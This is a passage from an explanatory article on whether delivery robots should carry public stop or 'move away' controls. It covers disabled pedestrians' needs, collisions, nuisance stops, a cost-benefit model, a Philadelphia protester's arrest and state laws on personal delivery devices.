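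Participants with low vision found some indicator lights too small or dim, and one had trouble telling the colours apart. Bhat and Zhao recommend bigger, brighter lights that use different blinking patterns instead of colours.

All 17 participants wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. Serve's robots have headlights and LEDs, but the company may add audio signals only "in certain markets", according to *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026). In *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, Lee, who works on accessibility at Serve and uses a wheelchair, writes about developing and testing more sounds and lights, but gives no results.

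Japan's national federations of blind and deaf people made more specific requests when PwC Consulting interviewed them for a 2025–26 economy ministry study of faster delivery robots. The blind federation wanted every manufacturer to use the same sound, at least 10 decibels above the surrounding noise and audible in heavy rain.

That standard is demanding because 10 decibels means ten times the sound power. If a busy street measures 70 decibels, the signal must be 80 decibels when it reaches the listener. Sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a robot 4 metres away would have to produce 92 decibels at 1 metre. This would be unpleasant for anyone beside it, and one of Bhat and Zhao's participants was so sensitive to sound that they couldn't stay at home with a robot vacuum running. A robot that measured street noise could at least be quieter on quiet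 streets.

The deaf federation said robots feel dangerous when they emerge from a blind spot or overtake from behind. It asked for flashing lights and a display that shows whether the robot is moving or stopped. But someone with a robot directly behind them might see neither, so the robot still has to keep its distance. A deafblind person, such as Girma, may perceive neither lights nor sounds.

PwC's summary of the interviews doesn't mention a stop button for the public, but the blind federation wanted two-way contact with the remote operator when something goes wrong. For deliveries, it wanted phone and email as alternatives to an app, and said touch controls are difficult. Many of Han and colleagues' participants, however, liked touchpads. The deaf federation wanted ways to communicate without speech. Companies therefore need to offer both voice and text.

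Coco shares data about obstacles such as fallen e-scooters with BlindSquare, a navigation app that warns blind people about hazards about 10 metres ahead. The app could also announce nearby robots, but this wouldn't let users control them.

### Why isn't it enough to stop the robot?

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. The robot stopped as he sped up to get round it, and he ran into it. Serve said the system that predicts pedestrians' movements and yields to them had instead caused the robot to block him, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). The robot then sensed someone close by and stopped completely, which the company calls its "fail-safe state". Chaney said it also backed into him, according to ABC7's *Delivery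 robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025).

A sudden stop is safe only if people behind the robot can also stop or swerve in time. Serve's robots brake at about 0.5 g, according to Streeter, so one travelling at 6 km/h stops in about 28 cm. A scooter following 1 metre behind at the same speed travels 1.67 metres in the second its rider might need to react, so it hits the robot before the rider brakes. The result would be much the same if a bystander had stopped the robot by pressing a button.

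A stationary robot can also trap someone. Suppose a woman in a manual wheelchair meets a stopped Starship robot on a pavement 1.2 metres wide, with a wall on one side and traffic on the other. The pavement widens at a driveway six metres beyond the robot.

If the robot stands against the wall, the narrowest pavement on which she could pass is

W = r + w + c

where r is the robot's width, w is the wheelchair's width and c is the clearance she needs. With a 57 cm robot, a 70 cm wheelchair and 10 cm of clearance, W is 1.37 metres. If the robot stands in the middle, she needs 80 cm on one side of it, so the pavement has to be 2.17 metres wide. On this pavement she can't get past wherever the robot stands.

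Pushing the robot sideways won't help either, because it has nowhere to go. If she pushes it backwards, her chair will roll away from it unless she locks the brakes. Turning back could mean a long detour, since 65% of American kerb ramps aren't fully accessible, according to a National League of Cities figure that Lee quotes.

A stop button would not clear the wheelchair user's path, and it would apply the brake, making the robot harder for a passer-by to drag away. She might also struggle to reach the button, because her footrests would touch the robot first and the pavement is too narrow for her to turn side-on. Pressing it would help only if it alerted an operator.

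A "back up" control would solve her problem if the robot worked. The robot would reach the driveway in 12 seconds, reversing at 0.5 metres per second. But if she had come up behind it, the same command would make it reverse into her.

A "move away" control would be safer, because the robot would detect where she was before choosing a direction. It could drive slowly to the nearest place with enough room for her to pass, and wait there. This would be less risky than letting strangers steer, because she wouldn't choose its destination. The robot could still misjudge its surroundings or meet someone coming the other way, so it would need to keep checking its sensors. Near a road or railway, an operator should approve the movement first. Nobody seems to have tested such a control on a street.

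**A voice command** could trigger the same movement without her having to reach for anything. It would be less useful to someone whose disability affects their speech, unless the robot also had a button. If the robot had no speech recognition, the command would work only if an operator was listening.

**A call to the operator** is the most realistic option today. Starship's *What happens when a person who is blind* says that a remote assistant gets a notification whenever a robot stops, and can take control. Someone may therefore already be watching the pedestrian through the cameras, but she has no way of knowing. If she has to find a phone number and explain the problem, that might take 30 seconds, and the robot then needs another 12 seconds to reach the driveway. If its motors have failed, she has to wait for someone to move it by hand.

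Reporting the robot afterwards might prevent the next obstruction. In the guide *Campus Delivery Robots*, Lewis (2020), a student who uses a cane, recommends telling the university's disability office when robots cause an accessibility problem.

### Which design requirements does the evidence support?

In the table, "supported" means that accidents or disabled people's experience show a need. It doesn't mean that a particular design works, because none of these studies tested a public control on a delivery robot.

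| Requirement | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A way to clear the path as well as halt the robot | Supported | Accidents in Pittsburgh and West Hollywood; interviews with wheelchair users |
| Signals that use both light and sound | Supported | Needs of blind and deaf pedestrians |
| Lights that don't rely on colour alone | Supported | Experience of people with low vision |
| A button people can find by touch | Supported | Trouble with flat buttons on vacuum robots |
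| A button people can reach without bending or stretching | Supported | A cane user's account; US guidelines for crossing buttons |
| Contact with the operator by voice and by text | Supported | Both Japanese federations |
| A "move away" button or voice command | Proposed | Requests for a way to make robots leave; no street test |
| The same sound on every robot, 10 decibels above street noise | Proposed | Japan's blind federation |
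| A robot that adjusts its height | Proposed | One workshop |
| Stopping when a cane touches the robot | Proposed | One man's uncertain account |

Some cities have kept the robots off their pavements instead. Toronto banned them from pavements and cycle lanes in December 2021 after its accessibility committee raised safety concerns, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options. A ban protects people who can't use any of these controls, but it takes away a delivery service that some disabled people want.

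## What if people stop robots without good reason?

A nuisance stop is a halt that a person causes when there is no danger, whether by mistake, as a prank or in protest. Companies can reasonably object to a public stop button because any control that lets a stranger stop a robot before it hits a toddler also lets a drunk person stop it for fun. The strength of that objection depends on how often people would misuse the button and how much disruption each misuse would cause.

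### How do people interfere with robots now?

Avride's robots began carrying Uber Eats orders in Philadelphia in March 2026. Within 18 days, one person had sat on a robot, another had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on one, and a third had kicked one over, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). The robot that was sat on had been about to cross a road, and it soon got away (6abc's *Center City Philadelphia puts Uber's delivery bot to the test*). The pair involved in the kicking eventually set the robot back on its wheels (6abc's *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*).

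Avride said in a statement that people in a new area may "test" a robot by stepping in front of it, and called this an expected phase (Sauertieg, *Philadelphians Are Yet Again Beating Up Robots*). If Avride is right, pranks should become rarer as the novelty wears off, but protests may not. Kwan Min Lee, who studies human–computer interaction, says a robot can stand in for people's worries about automation, inequality and surveillance (Wong, 2026, *You're Not Alone. Many People Feel Sympathy For Delivery Robots*). Those worries could grow as the robots become more common.

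Some apparent abuse is a reaction to something the robot did. In April 2026, an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner. She kicked it in what she called a knee-jerk reaction, and it came at her once or twice more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). Avride said the robot had made "minor contact" while finishing a turn. A company that kept only the video of the kick would probably classify her as a vandal.

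These stories don't show how often this happens, and the TikTok videos and street observations in San José and Pittsburgh can't show it either. Avride told the newspaper it has no publicly available data on the number of incidents or complaints.

During the Haneda trial, organisers logged every press of a stop button, and passers-by made none in about 70 hours of service. This puts a rough limit on the rate of nuisance presses. If passers-by made three in that time on average, there would still be a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none, so the trial is compatible with any rate from zero to about one press every 23 hours. Staff were close by, which may have discouraged pranks, so the rate on an ordinary street could be higher.

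### Would a button make things worse?

Anyone can already delay a robot by standing in front of it, so a button that paused it for a few seconds would let pranksters do almost nothing they can't do now.

A latching emergency stop would make needless stops more disruptive, because the robot stays halted after the person leaves. Someone who blocks robots with their body can hold up only one at a time and has to stay there. With a latching button, the same person could stop every robot on a street, and the company would have to send someone to each one.

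Theft is a smaller worry. A halted robot is an easier target, and an Avride robot costs about $10,000. But it also weighs about 150 pounds (68 kg), according to the company, and its cameras and radio should keep working after a stop. (New Jersey's resource centre gives the weight as up to 55 pounds, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that figure as the load the robot can carry.)

The most serious objection is that a prank could leave a robot on a crossing or a kerb ramp. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Stop Immediately* (2026), John Roberts, who leads a petition against the robots in Chicago, says there have been reports of malfunctioning robots blocking emergency vehicles at crossings. A robot stopped on a crossing as a prank could block them in the same way.

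### How could companies limit the damage?

**A short timed halt** would stop the robot for perhaps 20 seconds. It would then check its surroundings and drive on unless somebody pressed the button again. A prank would delay the robot only briefly, but a person with a real worry would have time to move a child away. However, the robot might set off again while the bystander was helping someone who was hurt. The remote operator should get an alert immediately and be able to extend the halt, and the robot should stay put if it has lost its connection.

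**A pause button separate from the emergency stop** would let people choose between a brief stop and a lasting one. But people in a hurry will press whichever button they see first, so both must stop the robot immediately and differ only in what happens afterwards. Two buttons are also harder to explain to bystanders than one.

**Having the operator review each stop before restarting the robot** would catch cases where somebody had a good reason to press the button. It needn't take much time. If people pressed the button on each of 1,000 robots five times a year and each review took a minute, the reviews would take about 83 hours a year. But operators make mistakes, as one did at the police tape in Los Angeles.

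If robots logged when and where each press happened, with video from before and after, the company could find the corners where pranks are common and those where its robots frighten people. Cameras may deter honest people as well as pranksters, as they did the painter in Pittsburgh. It would help to post a notice that nobody will get into trouble for a well-meant press.

Of these measures, the Haneda trial used logging and an alert to the control system, but only operators pressed the buttons. The studies of passers-by in Sydney and Pittsburgh did not test a timed halt or a pause button, so they don't show whether strangers would use one sensibly.

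### When is a public stop control worth having?

A public control is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the nuisance stops:

D × s × H > N × C

D is the number of dangerous events, s is the share of them that bystanders stop in time, H is the harm per event, N is the number of nuisance stops and C is the cost of each nuisance stop. All the figures in this example are assumptions for 1,000 robots over one year.

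| Quantity | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous events (D) | 20 |
| Share stopped in time (s) | 10% |
| Harm per event (H) | $50,000 |
| Nuisance stops (N) | 5,000, or five per robot |
| Cost of each (C), if the robot restarts after a remote check | $5 |
| Cost of each (C), if an employee has to go to the robot | $40 |

The button prevents 20 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $100,000 of harm. The nuisance stops cost $25,000 if robots can restart after a remote check and $200,000 if an employee has to visit each stopped robot. On these assumptions, a pause button is worth having, but a latching emergency stop is worth having only if people misuse it much less than they would a pause button.

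The result depends most on the number of nuisance stops, which is unknown. At $5 each, the button breaks even at 20 nuisance stops per robot per year. A robot that works from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, as Avride's are scheduled to do in Philadelphia, is out for 4,380 hours a year. If the Haneda trial had one robot out at a time, its limit of three presses in 70 hours would allow up to about 190 nuisance stops per robot per year. Nuisance stops could then cost the fleet anywhere from nothing to $950,000 a year. By comparison, raising the share of events stopped in time from 2% to 20% increases the benefit only from $20,000 to $200,000.

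This number is also the easiest to measure. At the assumed rate, a one-month trial with 100 robots would record about 42 nuisance stops, enough for a useful estimate. The same trial would have about a one-in-six chance of including a dangerous event, so the share of these events that bystanders stop in time will remain uncertain for much longer.

Nuisance stops could cost more if they leave robots in dangerous places. If one in 10,000 led to a $50,000 injury, that would add $5 to the average cost of each stop and halve the break-even rate to ten per robot. This is a good reason to design a pause that lets a robot finish crossing a street when its path is clear, while keeping an emergency stop for a robot that is hitting someone.

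The sum also doesn't show how the losses are divided. The company bears most of the cost of nuisance stops, while the injured pedestrian bears most of the harm unless the company compensates them. A company that considers only its own costs may therefore reject a button whose overall benefits outweigh its costs.

### Why did police arrest a woman for blocking a robot?

On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired University of Pennsylvania professor, stood in front of an Avride robot making an Uber Eats delivery in central Philadelphia. She had been blocking Uber Eats robots for months, but this was the first time the police became involved, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026).

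Police said they went to the 1200 block of Filbert Street at about 1:16 p.m. after a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot". They said officers asked the woman to step aside so the robot could complete its delivery, and that she ignored multiple commands to move. Officers issued her a criminal violation notice for disorderly conduct, according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026).

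Marvin doesn't deny that she refused to move. She told PhillyVoice that she had been there "quite a long time" when the officers approached. She says the robots take work from human couriers and that her First Amendment rights to free speech and assembly allow her to protest against them on a pavement. She says she takes care not to block pedestrians. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she plans to dispute the charge in court, and *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she intends to block robots again.

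The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the protest was lawful. Neither suggests the robot was about to hurt anybody. The case won't settle whether someone may halt a robot for a few seconds to protect a child. A person who did that would normally be gone before any officer arrived. But people who see only the headline may conclude that touching or blocking a robot will get them arrested.

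### What may a bystander lawfully do?

Pennsylvania classifies delivery robots as pedestrians and gives them the same rights, but requires them to yield to all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas, according to the state's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. This rule helps someone who briefly steps in front of a robot, but it probably doesn't entitle anyone to block one for hours, since it settles only who goes first.

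Other states have similar rules, which mostly put duties on the robot or the company.

| State | What the law or bill provides |
| --- | --- |
| Virginia | Robots have a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities on pavements and crossings |
| New Hampshire | The same, but robots must yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them |
| Louisiana | A 2026 act treats operating a robot like walking or cycling, with exceptions |
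| Iowa | Breaking the rules for operating robots is a simple misdemeanour |
| Kentucky (2026 bill) | Robots may not unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic |
| New York (2026 bill) | Companies must describe how they can intervene after breakdowns and how police should deal with a robot |

The table draws on the Virginia General Assembly, the New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026), the Iowa Legislature (2021), the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9950* (2026). It shows the two bills as introduced.

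None of these provisions makes it an offence for a passer-by to stop a robot. A state could create one, as the American vehicle administrators' association advised in 2021. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1233* (2026), as filed, would penalise people who damage an "autonomous vehicle". These penalties probably wouldn't cover delivery robots, because the bill also provides that a delivery robot is not a vehicle unless a law expressly defines it as one.

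General criminal law still applies. Philadelphia police told the Inquirer that people who vandalise a robot could be charged with criminal mischief or a code violation, depending on the damage and the circumstances. Taking a robot could be theft, and refusing a police order can lead to a disorderly conduct charge, as it did in Marvin's case.

Someone who briefly stops a robot to prevent an injury is in a much stronger legal position than someone who stops it without good reason. American criminal law generally recognises a defence of necessity, which covers people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm. It usually applies only if the danger was immediate and the person did no more than they reasonably needed to. Pulling a robot away from a toddler would very likely qualify, even if the robot got scratched. Stopping one because it looked lost might not, but the police and the company would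 have little reason to complain about a delay of a few seconds that caused no damage.

A passer-by can't be expected to work this out in two seconds. Even in Japan, where the law requires a stop button, people have to guess whether they may press it. A state could remove the doubt by protecting anyone who stops a robot because they reasonably believe it is about to cause harm, much as Good Samaritan laws protect people who give first aid.

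Delivery robot companies in Maryland must file an emergency response plan that includes procedures to disable a robot when public safety requires it, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*. The department makes the plans available to local emergency agencies, but the plans do not give passers-by permission to disable robots.

Reporting a robot afterwards is legal everywhere, though not always easy. Gordon-Washington made about ten phone calls over half a day to complain and follow up with Uber, Avride and several public bodies. Pennsylvania's transport department accepts complaints by email and can suspend or revoke a company's permission to operate.

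### Is helping a delivery robot unpaid work?

When a passer-by frees a stuck robot, the company saves the cost of sending an employee. According to Yu and colleagues, Dobrosovestnova and Reinboth distinguish between viewing this help as invisible labour ("helping-as-work") and emphasising the feelings and relationships involved ("helping-as-care").

Help from passers-by could save a delivery company a lot of money. Suppose that each of 1,000 robots gets stuck once a week, passers-by free half of them, and each rescue saves the company a $40 visit. The company then saves about $1 million a year. If each rescue takes ten seconds, the helpers together spend only about 72 hours a year. People can cite the savings to argue that this help is work, or the ten seconds to argue that it is ordinary kindness. Such a small effort is valuable because the helper is already there.

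The objection is stronger when the robot replaces a paid courier. Marvin blocks robots because she thinks companies are getting rid of workers to enrich themselves, and passers-by who free stuck robots without pay make it cheaper to replace those workers. But someone who lifts a robot out of a gutter may only want to clear the pavement for the next wheelchair user, or may feel sorry for the robot.

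Companies encourage that sympathy. Wong reports that Avride and Coco deliberately make their robots look cute, partly to protect them on the street. Lee thinks that designing machines to bring out protective feelings raises an ethical question. Yu and colleagues add a third approach, "helping-as-play", in which the robot turns the task into a game. A game may make helping more pleasant, but the company still benefits, and the player may not notice they are doing it a favour.

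Pushing a stuck robot free once is best seen as a courtesy, like pushing a stranger's car out of the snow. Such help starts to look like unpaid work when a company employs fewer people to rescue its robots because it expects the public to do it. Stopping a robot that is about to hit someone is different because the bystander acts to protect the person in danger, and would do the same if a charity owned the robot.
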